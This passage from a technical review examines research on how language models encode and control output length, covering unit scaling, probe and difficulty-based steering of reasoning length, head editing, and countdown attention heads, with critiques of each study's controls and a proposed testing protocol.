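Moon and colleagues also had 80 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate summaries of 100 sentences in each setting, scoring conciseness and informativeness from 1 to 5. All the summaries came from Llama-2-13B-Chat with the Priming prompt. They evaluated the original and fine-tuned models separately, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

| Summary | Original: concise | Original: informative | Fine-tuned: concise | Fine-tuned: informative |
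|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Factor 10 | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| Reference | 3.58 | 3.68 | 3.45 | 3.28 |

At factor 10, informativeness ratings fell slightly, by 0.07 in the original model and 0.12 in the fine-tuned one, although the paper's abstract describes the method as controlling length without losing informativeness. These drops are larger than the differences between the unscaled summaries and the references, which never exceed 0.03. Conciseness stayed the same in the original model and rose by 0.01 in the fine-tuned one. The significant difference in conciseness that Moon and colleagues mark is between factors of 10 (3.47) and −10 (3.33) in the fine-tuned model.

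The raters' scores were also not very sensitive to length. Even between two opposite scaling factors, they differed by only 0.14 on a five-point scale, so similar ratings are weak evidence that scaling leaves the content intact.

### Translations, stories and other models

Moon and colleagues identified the units with summarization prompts, but scaling them also affected output length when the model translated 500 English sentences into German and when it wrote the last sentence of 1,571 five-sentence stories. They conclude that different tasks share these units.

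The story task is more informative than the translation task because it has no source sentence to copy, so copying alone can't easily explain a change in length. Its prompt also gives no target length, whereas the translation prompt gives the lengths of the source sentence and its translation, and the difference between them. But the model writes only one sentence in the story task, so the result doesn't show that the units affect the length of an essay or a chain of reasoning.

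The quality measures also differed. For translations, Moon and colleagues averaged BLEU-1 and BLEU-2, which measure how many single words and word pairs also occur in a reference translation. For stories, they used perplexity under a Qwen2.5 model. Dull or repetitive sentences can also have low perplexity, so low perplexity cannot establish that the ending was good.

Scaling was much less successful in other language models. Moon and colleagues could change length in the untuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which use standard multi-head attention, where each head has its own queries, keys and values. Scaling the top units did not control length effectively in untuned models with grouped-query attention, where several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory.

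Nothing in the probe results suggested this failure. With the No-constraint prompt, the probes predicted the elapsed count from the second attention layer slightly better in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which both use grouped-query attention, than in Llama-2-7B.

Grouped-query attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scaling worked in these models after fine-tuning, which does not change how the attention heads share keys and values. Both untuned models in which scaling worked are Llama-2 models, so some other property of that family could be responsible. Comparing them with Llama-2-70B, which also uses grouped-query attention, would be a fairer test.

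### The units used for comparison

Scaling the lowest-ranked units barely changed the length of the summaries. For the midfielder sentence, scaling the ten lowest-ranked units produced the same seven-word summary at all four factors. Moon and colleagues take this as evidence that these units play little part in encoding length.

This control would be convincing if the low-ranked units had activations about as large as the top ones. Scaling a unit by 10 changes it by nine times its own value. If a top unit is typically 0.5 and a low-ranked unit 0.01, the changes are 4.5 and 0.09. The second may be too small to alter any word of the output, whatever the unit encodes. Moon and colleagues refer to the groups as the "top-k" and "smallest-k" activated units, but they describe the low-ranked group only by its near-zero $R^2$ and do not say that they matched the groups for activation size.

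The ranking may even tend to place units with small activations in the control group. Each single-unit probe apparently used unscaled activations, and its training stopped after five passes through the data without improvement. A probe whose input stays close to zero would need very large weights to predict counts between 1 and 20. Training might stop before the weights grew that large, leaving the unit with a near-zero score.

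A useful second control would be to change ten random units in this layer, which would show how often such a change affects output length at all. Moon and colleagues don't describe this test. Without it, we can't rule out that many sets of ten large units would have a similar effect.

### Choosing units by their effect on length

A study can select units for their estimated influence on the answer, to avoid choosing units that predict length but don't affect it. *From Outcome to Representation* does this with a method called Integrated Policy Gradient, which borrows from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a trainer rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Integrated Policy Gradient keeps the weights fixed and estimates how the activations contribute to the reward.

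1. The model writes a small group of answers to a question by sampling. The paper uses groups of three or five.
2. Each answer receives a reward, which for this purpose depends on its number of tokens. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives the answer's advantage, $A$. If the reward is the token count itself, answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2.
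3. For each token written, the method computes how a small increase in a unit would change the token's log-probability, and multiplies the result by $A$. A unit scores highly if raising it makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more likely and those of poorly rewarded answers less likely.
4. The effect of a small increase may not hold for a large one. The method therefore repeats the calculation at ten points between zero and the unit's actual value, averages the results and multiplies them by the actual value.
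5. It averages the scores over a set of questions and keeps the units with the highest.

With zero as the starting point, the score of unit $i$ for one question is

$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_t h_{t,i}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[A\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \alpha h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right]d\alpha.$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is the unit's activation at token $t$, $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text before it and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the token. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations $h_t$ go from zero to their actual values.

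The score estimates the effect of ablating a unit. For example, if raising a unit's value by 1 adds 30 tokens to the expected answer length, a unit with a value of 2 scores 60 without the normalization in step 2. Setting that unit to zero would then shorten the expected answer by 60 tokens. Real effects are not linear and units interact, so the estimate for a single unit can be wrong.

*From Outcome to Representation* applies the length reward to DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The experiment takes the top 1% of the residual stream's 1,536 coordinates, which the paper calls neurons. This is about 15 coordinates in one layer. As the scaling factor rose, the model's answers to GSM8K problems gradually shortened, without a loss of accuracy according to the paper. The paper plots the lengths and accuracies but does not tabulate them. In a separate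 experiment, it reports 75.2% accuracy on GSM8K for the unmodified model.

Amplifying the top units shortened the answers, which is puzzling. The paper defines the length reward as increasing with the number of tokens, so the top units should be those that make answers longer. The paper also allows a reward that falls with length, to favour concise answers, and the result would make sense if the experiment used that version. Otherwise, the estimated effects had the wrong sign, even though the selected units did influence length.

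The paper tests its method more thoroughly on accuracy. The features it tests are directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the residual stream. Setting the highest-scoring features to zero lowered accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while setting random features to zero lowered it only to 59.8%. Scores on general instructions fell only from 12.1 to 10.8, slightly less than the fall to 9.8 with random features. A corresponding test for length would set the length units to zero and check whether the answers became longer or shorter than with random units.

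Another comparison shows that the estimates can be rough. The researchers set random groups of coordinates to zero, recorded which groups reduced accuracy the most, and used the units in those groups as a reference set for the units their method had selected. The overlap was 31% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 25% for DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, against 6% for a random selection. The method is far better than chance at finding units that matter when removed, but most of the units it selected were not in the reference set. Part of the mismatch may come from the reference set, since testing units in groups doesn't isolate the effect of each one.

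The accuracy experiments also show why controls need to match the selected units in activation size. On 30 problems from a maths competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 10.0% unmodified and 20.0% with the selected units amplified. Amplifying random units gave 16.7%, and amplifying the units with the largest activations also gave 20.0%. Units with large activations can also affect length without being selected for it. In a test on coding problems, amplifying them reduced the average answer from 212 to 162 tokens. *From Outcome to Representation* reports these controls for accuracy but not for its length units.

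### A protocol for testing length units

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these experiments and adds the missing controls.

Experimenters should choose the units on one set of prompts and test them on another. They should record the average of each unit's activation $a$ and its typical size, $\sqrt{\text{average of } a^2}$, over the answer positions. They should also state whether the intervention includes the last prompt position, which produces the first answer token.

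Researchers can compare a set of ten chosen units with many control sets of two kinds. Random sets contain any ten units from the same layer, while size-matched sets replace each chosen unit with another of nearly the same typical size. If the chosen units were no different from the matched ones, the chosen set would change length more than all of 99 matched sets only about once in 100 times.

A reasonable series of scaling factors is −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. Small steps around 1 keep the activations closer to normal and show whether the length changes steadily or jumps when the model breaks down. A factor of 0 ablates the unit, and setting the unit to its average is a second form of ablation worth testing. Scaling only the unit's deviation from its average $\mu$ by a factor $c$, so that $a$ becomes $\mu + c(a-\mu)$, helps separate the effect of the varying signal from that of a constant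 push. For example, at a factor of 10, a unit with an average of 2.1 and a current value of 2.2 goes to 3.1 instead of 22.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) shows how to test a finer series of changes. It shifts feed-forward neurons by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2 and records the probability of the correct answer token after each shift. This takes 100 runs for every combination of neuron, token and prompt, so the experiment samples neurons at random. Adding a fixed amount changes every neuron's activation equally, unlike multiplying by a fixed factor. The paper correlates the shifts with the changes in probability and reports the absolute value of the correlation. A length study would also need the sign, to show whether raising the unit's activation makes stopping more or less likely.

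**Researchers can measure the probability of stopping on a fixed text.** They run the same finished answer through the model with and without the intervention and record the probability of EOS at every position. Because the text is the same in both runs, a change in content cannot cause the difference. This measure also detects effects that greedy decoding hides. If EOS has a probability of 0.05 at every token, sampled answers average 20 tokens, and at 0.04 they average 25. Greedy decoding would not stop in either case, because it would always choose a more probable token.

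In one-sentence answers, the probability of the full stop may be more revealing than that of EOS. The reference summary of the midfielder sentence ends with a full stop after "Russia", while the summary at −10 has a comma there and continues for ten more words. That comma committed the model to the longer version before EOS became a likely option.

Experiments that scale or ablate units should let the model write freely and report the whole distribution of output lengths, including the median and the spread. They should also count the answers that collapse, repeat themselves or reach the token limit. Length should be measured in both words and tokens, because a long string without spaces would look like a short answer if only words were counted.

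**Quality is best compared at equal length.** If scaling produces summaries of about 12 words, they can be compared with summaries from the unscaled model when it is asked for 12 words. Otherwise, summaries may score higher on a metric such as ROUGE-L because of their length rather than their content. For summaries made only by deleting words from the source, the source sentence cut to the same length is another useful baseline. The midfielder summary at −10 would be no better than this baseline, since it is the last 19 words of the source.

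To allow for redundancy, researchers can ablate the best unit, then the best 10, 100 and 1,000, and do the same with the size-matched controls. If answers end in the same places until the sets are so large that ablating the controls also damages the text, the experiment provides no evidence that the model relies on the chosen units to determine when to stop.

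## Steering along a length direction

Scaling single units changes only a small part of the length information in a layer. In the ranking of Llama-2's units, many coordinates together predicted length much better than any one of them. Moving all the coordinates at once, each in proportion to its weight, may therefore be a better way to change the length information that later layers receive.

### How the push works

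Steering with a probe adds $\alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$ to the residual stream at one layer, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $\alpha$ is the strength.

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, $h = (3, 1)$, and the probe's weights are $w = (3, 4)$, which have norm 5. The probe's reading is 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 13. With $\alpha = 5$, the operation adds (3, 4), so the stream becomes (6, 5) and the reading becomes 38. In general, the reading rises by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, which is 25 here.

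Raising the reading by 25 through the first coordinate alone would take a push of about 8.3 (25/3) instead of 5. The gap widens as more coordinates share the signal. With 4,096 equal weights, a single coordinate needs a push 64 times as large as a push along $w$. Larger pushes are more likely to damage the text.

The best direction for reading length may be a poor one for changing it. In the three-unit example from the section on ranking, unit A minus unit C gave the count exactly, although C alone did not track the count. Steering along that probe would raise A but also lower C. Another option is to subtract the average activations in short cases from those in long cases. In the example, the average at counts 3 and 4 minus the average at counts 1 and 2 is 2 for A and 0 for C, so steering along this vector does not change C.

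### Llama-3.1-8B at three layers

Merzouk and colleagues steered with their Remaining Count Probe. The probe reads all layers, so they split its weight vector into one slice per layer and tested the slices for layers 8, 16 and 24 separately. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems at each steering strength, steering at every position and cutting answers off at 1,024 tokens.

| $\alpha$ | Layer 8: mean length | Layer 8: at cutoff | Layer 16: mean length | Layer 16: at cutoff | Layer 24: mean length | Layer 24: at cutoff |
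|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 | 0% | 318 | 25.3% | 111 | 0% |
| −8 | 22 | 0% | 58 | 0.2% | 155 | 0% |
| −4 | 145 | 0.6% | 166 | 0% | 213 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 232 | 0.5% | 230 | 0.5% | 227 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 202 | 0.8% | 798 | 67.1% | 240 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 862 | 82.5% | 1,023 | 99.9% | 283 | 2.1% |
| 12 | 1,024 | 100% | 1,024 | 100% | 741 | 58.0% |

Answer length rises with every increase in steering strength only at layer 24. The mean there rises from 155 tokens at a strength of −8 to 283 at a strength of 8, compared with 227 without steering. At layer 16, 67% of answers already reach the cutoff at a strength of 4, while the same strength at layer 8 shortens answers.

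The joint fit may explain the odd behaviour at layer 8. The residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so the probe's weights at one layer can partly correct for its weights at another. The weights for a single layer therefore need not point towards longer answers on their own. Steering with a separate probe for each layer would test whether this is the cause.

Even at layer 24, equal increases in steering strength add very different numbers of tokens. Going from 0 to 4 adds 13 tokens, from 4 to 8 adds 43, and from 8 to 12 adds 458. Each step raises the probe's reading by the same amount, so if this reading directly determined where the model stops, each step should add about the same number of tokens.

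To check quality, Merzouk and colleagues measured the steered text's average negative log-likelihood per token under the unsteered model. Higher values mean less probable text. Without steering, the average was 0.18, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.84. Steering at layer 24 with a strength of −8 raised it to 0.31, a probability of 0.73. At layer 8 with a strength of −12, it was 5.13, a probability of 0.006, so the short answers there are almost certainly garbage. The measure doesn't detect endless repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. At layer 8 with a strength of 12, every answer ran to the cutoff, yet the average was only 0.24.

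They did not measure whether the steered answers were correct, so a 155-token solution may be missing necessary steps. They also chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to 8 after seeing the sweep. All 18 steered runs differed from the unsteered ones at p < 0.0001, so chance is not the main concern. But only one of the three layers behaved as hoped, and finding out whether a similar layer exists elsewhere would require a test on another model or dataset.

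They also did not steer along a random direction. They point out that opposite signs have opposite effects at layer 24, which is consistent with a direction specific to length. Many random directions would have opposite effects too, because a vector that raises the score of EOS when added will usually lower it when subtracted. Comparing the probe's direction with many random ones at the same strength would be a better test.

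### Vectors from hard and easy problems

Length matters most in reasoning models, which write out their working between two special markers before they answer. According to DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model, cited in *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 lifts average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% but uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers* (2026) lists four ways to control the amount of reasoning: training, effort settings, prompts that ask for brevity, and steering.

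Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B and four distilled models, which are Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A linear probe on the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation above 0.8.

Sheng and colleagues built their steering vector from differences in problem difficulty, not from this probe. They averaged the activations at the opening marker for each of the five difficulty levels in the MATH dataset, then subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that harder problems took. To steer the model, they added the average of the four vectors,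 multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, at every layer and every position. The table gives reasoning tokens and accuracy on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on a task that asks what a piece of code will output.

| Model and task | $\lambda = -0.2$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 14B, GPQA | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
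| Distilled 32B, GPQA | 266 tokens, 17.4% | 5,881 tokens, 55.8% | 7,274 tokens, 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |
| Distilled 1.5B, code | 1,972 tokens, 26.3% | 4,682 tokens, 8.7% | 10,482 tokens, 0.8% |
| Distilled 7B, code | 281 tokens, 61.9% | 1,626 tokens, 79.2% | 4,688 tokens, 80.9% |
| QwQ-32B, code | 1,054 tokens, 93.7% | 1,682 tokens, 99.1% | 2,927 tokens, 98.5% |

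Negative steering shortens the reasoning in every row and usually lowers accuracy substantially. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The distilled 14B and 32B models score well below that at −0.2, which suggests that many of their answers contained no valid choice.

Two models are exceptions to this pattern. The 14B model produces shorter reasoning on GPQA when steered in the positive direction. The 1.5B model does better on the code task as its reasoning gets shorter, and Sheng and colleagues found that its overlong answers tended to reach the token limit or didn't follow the instructions.

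A moderate positive push slightly improved accuracy on maths. The 14B model made the largest gain, from 61.25% to 67.08% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is 14 more correct answers out of 240. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, no model gained more than 0.62 points.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models set their amount of reasoning in advance. The probe's predictions support this as far as predictions can, but the steering is weaker evidence because they changed the activations at every token of the reasoning. Changing them only at the opening marker would test for an advance plan more directly.

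### Progress through the reasoning

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (*Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, 2025) trained a linear probe on a different quantity, the fraction of its reasoning the model has completed. Halfway through, this is 0.5 whether the trace is 200 tokens long or 2,000. They steered two distilled models towards higher progress, which should make the reasoning end sooner, and counted correct answers under tight token budgets. The results below are for the 32B Qwen model on MATH-500. Wrong answers include only those the model completed, not cases where it ran out of tokens.

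| Setting | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36 right, 2 wrong | 154 right, 2 wrong | 278 right, 2 wrong |
| Steered, $\alpha = 100$ | 100 right, 6 wrong | 201 right, 12 wrong | 284 right, 12 wrong |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 53 right, 6 wrong | 211 right, 3 wrong | 316 right, 5 wrong |
| Both | 148 right, 12 wrong | 256 right, 34 wrong | 300 right, 37 wrong |

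Steering nearly triples the number of correct answers at 512 tokens but adds only six at 2,048, where the prompt alone does better, so most of the benefit comes from finishing within the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 11% of the completed answers were wrong with steering and the prompt together, against under 1% for the unmodified model. This contradicts the statement by Eisenstadt and colleagues that errors did not become more frequent. Part of the rise could come from harder problems that the unmodified model never finished, though the prompt alone completed almost as many answers with only five errors.

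The smaller Llama model gained less. At 2,048 tokens on MATH-500, steering alone reduced its correct answers from 112 to 102. On GSM8K, adding steering to the brevity prompt cut its average response from about 500 tokens to under 350.

Eisenstadt and colleagues added the vector after the last attention layer so that it would not alter the information the model stores for later tokens. They interpret the shorter traces as evidence that the model uses its progress estimate, but the experiment leaves that open. After the last attention layer, little remains except to convert the stream into token scores, so the vector favours some tokens and disfavours others in much the same way at every step. The altered progress value can reach an attention layer only through the words the model then writes, and the experiment shows that those words affect the length of the trace.

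### Long traces minus short ones

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) ran three distilled models on 1,000 GSM8K training problems and built a length vector by subtracting the average activations in reasoning traces under 100 tokens from those in traces over 1,000 tokens. Adding the vector lengthened the reasoning in all three models, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning. On GSM8K, adding the vector raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered the 1.5B model's by about 10. On the hardest MATH problems, shortening the reasoning reduced accuracy, and lengthening it had no consistent benefit.

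They then looked for attention heads whose average output pointed in the direction of short reasoning, and edited the top 2%. If $v$ is the unit vector in that direction, the edit replaces a head's output matrix $W$ with $W(I - vv^\top)$, which removes the part of the head's output along $v$. For example, if $v = (0, 1)$, a head that used to output (3, 4) now outputs (3, 0). Unlike steering, which adds the same vector at every token, the edit removes only what these heads would have added along $v$.

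| Model | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after | Hardest MATH: before | Hardest MATH: after | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 14B | 90.8% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 91.2% | +3.5% |
| Distilled 8B | 82.3% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 85.9% | +3.6% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 79.2% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 74.9% | −6.7% |

Accuracy on GSM8K rises by 3 to 7 points while the average length barely changes, so longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The 1.5B model's largest gain, from 68.5% to 86.2% on elementary maths questions, came at least partly from following the multiple-choice format more often. Sun and colleagues attribute the original errors to overly short reasoning, but on GSM8K the unedited 8B model got 88.9% right on its shortest 5% of traces, compared with 82.3% overall, presumably because easy problems need few steps. The edit may remove a tendency to skip steps or ignore instructions,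 which has short traces as only one of its effects.

### Other ways to lengthen or shorten reasoning

*Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* (2025) comes closest to scaling single units. It uses a few contrasting examples to find a small set of activations in the last few layers, then amplifies them. Together with inserted "wait" tokens, the amplification makes a model without special training reason at length, check itself more often and answer more accurately. Inserting "wait" can lengthen reasoning on its own, so the combined result does not show how much the amplification contributes.

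One contrasting pair may be enough to find a usable vector. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) derives one from a long and a short line of reasoning for the same problem, and reports that the vector can lengthen or shorten a distilled 7B model's reasoning on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the difference between fast and slow reasoning, and reports that accuracy improves as reasoning gets slower and longer.

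Steering at a fixed strength does not adjust for a problem's difficulty. FR-Ponder trains a small controller to apply the vector according to difficulty. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method and cites 30 to 40% fewer tokens with up to 10% better accuracy.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) shows most clearly how far steering can control length. It steers towards or away from the region that activations approach as the reasoning finishes. Length changes almost steadily with steering strength up to 0.8 in either direction, and accuracy changes by only about 1% at strengths up to 0.4. Fewer than 1% of traces loop at strengths up to 0.5, but beyond 0.8 the model keeps repeating the same steps, so the extra tokens contain no further reasoning.

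### Directions compared with single units

No study has applied both methods to the same model and task, so the comparison has to be rough.

| Intervention | Change in length | Side effects | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling ten units (Moon and colleagues) | One summary: from 7 words to 6 or 10, and to 19 at −10 | Near-copies and broken text at −10 | Llama-2-7B and 13B; others after fine-tuning |
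| Probe direction (Merzouk and colleagues) | 32% shorter to 25% longer on average | Accuracy unknown; many answers hit the cutoff at 12 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Difficulty direction (Sheng and colleagues) | QwQ-32B on GPQA: 20% shorter to 22% longer | Accuracy falls by 12 and 5 points at the extremes | Five Qwen-based models, with exceptions, and a distilled Llama-8B |
| Progress direction (Eisenstadt and colleagues) | About 30% shorter in one setting | More wrong answers at larger budgets | Distilled Qwen-32B and Llama-8B |

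The clearest advantage of steering along a direction over scaling single units is the range of models it works in. Scaling single units failed in untuned models with grouped-query attention, but steering works in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention and which Merzouk and colleagues did not fine-tune. Grouped-query attention therefore does not prevent controlling length through activations. The results may differ because length is spread more widely in these models, or because steering acts on the whole residual stream at a later layer.

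Steering along a direction does not clearly offer a wider usable range than scaling single units. Moderate steering changes length by a fifth to a third, and stronger steering tends to cause loops, cutoffs or invalid answers, much as scaling single units by −10 did. A fair comparison would scale the top units and steer along a probe's direction at the same site in the same model, with changes of equal size, and measure how far each method can move the length before accuracy falls by, say, one point.

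### A length estimate or a habit

Long reasoning traces contain more rechecking than short ones, so a vector that separates the two may represent rechecking instead of an estimate of length. Suppose a trace has ten steps of 40 tokens and three rechecks of 100 tokens, 700 in all. A vector that suppressed the rechecks would cut the trace to 400 tokens without changing any representation of length. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) finds that such habits can be steered in distilled models, with separate vectors for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty.

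In an example from Eisenstadt and colleagues, a model has to seat eight people around a table. The unmodified model keeps writing "Wait" and raising new doubts, and it passes 2,048 tokens without an answer. The steered model answers correctly in 806. Steering seems to have changed the model's habit of rechecking its work. Eisenstadt and colleagues' progress estimate also tends to drop when a model starts to verify its work, and Merzouk and colleagues' estimate of remaining tokens jumps at "Wait". Length estimates therefore change along with rechecking even without steering, which makes the two hard to separate.

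The results of Sheng and colleagues point more towards the stopping decision. Their vector changed the score of the marker that ends the reasoning far more than the scores of random tokens, and it left the length of the final answer largely unchanged. They argue that it also promotes reflection, because a positive push raised the score of "Wait". But at $\lambda = 0.2$ the average rise was about 0.00000009, which changes the odds of "Wait" by less than one part in ten million. The effect could still be larger at the few points where "Wait" is a plausible next word.

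Sheng and colleagues also tested whether changing the end marker's score alone would be enough. Multiplying it by 0.8 left almost no correct answers in any of the five models. Doubling it cut the 7B model's reasoning from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but the final answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. They conclude that the marker's score results from the plan rather than causing it. Multiplication is a poor test of this, since doubling raises a positive score but lowers a negative one. Adding a fixed amount to the score at every step would more closely imitate the vector's effect on the marker.

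Testing on open-ended lists would help separate the explanations. A request to name some animals doesn't set a length and gives the model little reason to recheck anything. If a vector derived from reasoning traces also lengthened such lists, it would be affecting something more general than rechecking. On maths problems, investigators could count rechecks and tokens per step separately, or prevent the model from writing "Wait" and similar words and measure how much of the effect remains.

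Steering a model toward shorter reasoning can save tokens by suppressing rechecks. This does no harm when the first attempt is right, but it loses the correct answer when a recheck would have caught a mistake. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models often reflect without any gain in accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) recommends checking whether a reasoning behaviour is associated with correct answers before rewarding it in training. Investigators could apply the same check to steering by taking traces in which a recheck corrected an error and measuring how many of those corrections remain when the model is steered.

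## Tracing how attention heads compare position with a target length

The steering results are hard to interpret because nobody knows how long a reasoning trace should be. A request for a ten-word sentence sets an exact length, so three words should remain after the seventh. Dunefsky and colleagues used such requests to trace a target length from the prompt to the layer where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compares it with the current position. They patched in activations that the model produces in ordinary runs, so their results are better evidence of how it normally stops than results from scaling or steering.

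### Swapping one target for another

The prompts have the form "Write a 10-word sentence ending in", followed by a word. Fixing the final word makes the end of the sentence easy to detect, because that word's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) should be high where the sentence is due to end and low before that. The patching works as follows, using targets of 6 and 10 words as an example.

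1. The model processes the prompt for a 6-word sentence, and the researchers save its activations.
2. It processes the prompt for a 10-word sentence with the same final word.
3. In this second run, the researchers replace the activation at a chosen token and layer with the one saved from the first run.
4. They read the final word's logit at the point where a 6-word sentence would end. If it rises, the copied activation carried the target length and later parts of the model used it.

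Repeating the swap at different tokens and layers shows where the model holds the target length. In "10-word", "-word" is a separate token. The target length is available at that token from about layer 4, and the last layer to use it there is layer 18 of 80. Before layer 4, attention has not yet brought the number over from the previous token, so there is nothing to swap. After layer 18, a swap is too late because the positions where the model writes the sentence have already received the target length.

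### Three heads in layer 18

To find the heads that read the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much each head's output drew on the "-word" token. The three that stood out are the countdown heads: L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30 (heads 24, 28 and 30 in layer 18).

This measure, the norm of the output from that one token, is closely tied to attention. The "-word" token comes before the sentence, so its value vector stays the same while the model writes. To get a head's output from this token, the output matrix transforms the value vector and the attention weight scales the result. If the transformed vector has a norm of 2, attention weights of 0.05 early in the sentence and 0.6 near its end give output norms of 0.1 and 1.2. The norm can therefore grow only if the current position attends more strongly to the stated length.

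The three countdown heads respond over different but overlapping ranges of distance from the end. They share one key-value head, because Llama-3.1-70B uses grouped-query attention with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, and heads 24 to 31 all use the same keys and values. Any difference in where the three heads attend must therefore come from their queries. The model can store one representation of the target length and compare it with the current position in three slightly different ways.

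### Lengths that the prompt only implies

A model often has to infer the target length. If a prompt lists several DNA sequences of the same length, the next one should probably have that length too, even though the prompt never states it. Dunefsky and colleagues based a second task on this pattern, asking the model to continue a series of equally long strings. The model used the same countdown heads in this task.

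The signals in the two tasks had a close linear relation, with an $r^2$ (squared correlation) of 0.93 to 0.97. Two signals can differ in scale and starting point even when $r^2$ is exactly 1, as when one runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other runs 5, 7, 9, 11. The result supports a shared countdown, but it doesn't show that later layers could treat the two signals as interchangeable.

Dunefsky and colleagues got the idea for the string task from a search through ordinary text. They averaged layer 18's attention output at a given distance from the end of a sentence and subtracted the average at all other positions. They used the difference as a probe on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of texts, and on 5,000 chat conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized and labelled the passages with high readings, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones.

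Besides the hashes and tweets mentioned in the first section, the probes gave high readings near the ends of these sequences:

- DNA sequences that follow others of the same length
- cells in text tables, which spaces pad to the width of the row above
- numbers rounded to a set number of digits
- a series of coin tosses written as H and T
- haikus, where one probe peaked at the line break after the second line and was negative at the break after the first

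The coin-toss example is the most relevant to free-form answers because the user asked for no particular number and the target came from the assistant's own reply. A chat model that begins with "Here are five reasons" similarly sets its own target. However, other models wrote these conversations and Llama only read them, so the example shows Llama following a countdown in existing text.

These examples are varied, but they don't show how reliable the probes are. The researchers chose them by hand from passages with high readings, and would have left out high readings in passages without a fixed length. The probes also read the summed output of all 64 heads in the layer, so heads other than the three countdown heads may have caused some of the readings. Labelling a random sample of the high readings would show how often they occur near the end of something with a set length.

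### How two curves can detect a match

The countdown heads use the dot product of query and key to compare a position with a length.

1. The key at the token that holds the target length encodes that length.
2. The query at the position where the model is writing encodes how far the sentence has got.
3. The dot product of the two is largest when the position is at or near the target.
4. A larger dot product gives the target's token more attention, so more of its value vector enters the residual stream at the current position. Later layers can read this as a sign that the end is close.

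Suppose a head places the numbers 1 to 12 around a clock face, 30° apart, and uses the same layout for target lengths and positions. The key for a target of 8 is at 240°, which has coordinates (−0.50, −0.87). The query for position 7 is at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.50). Their dot product is 0.87, the cosine of the 30° between them. The last two columns of the table show the results if the head used the plain numbers instead.

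| Position | Clock, target 6 | Clock, target 8 | Plain numbers, target 6 | Plain numbers, target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 30 | 40 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 36 | 48 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 42 | 56 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 48 | 64 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 54 | 72 |

When counts are represented as positions on a clock, the match between the current count and the target is highest when the two are equal. If they are stored as plain numbers, their product keeps growing after the sentence should have ended, so it doesn't mark where to stop. Gurnee and colleagues use this argument to explain why models store counts along curves. The same argument applies to a single length unit whose value rises steadily with the elapsed count. Such a unit can be easy to probe, but an attention head can't use it alone to detect that the target has been reached. A feed-forward block could subtract one count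 from the other if both were available at the same token position.

Rotating the queries by 30° makes the head peak one word before the target. It then gives the same match, 0.87, with 0 words left and with 2 left. A second head that peaks at 3 words left gives 0.00 and 0.87 in those cases, so the two heads together can distinguish them. This is a good reason for a model to have several countdown heads with overlapping ranges.

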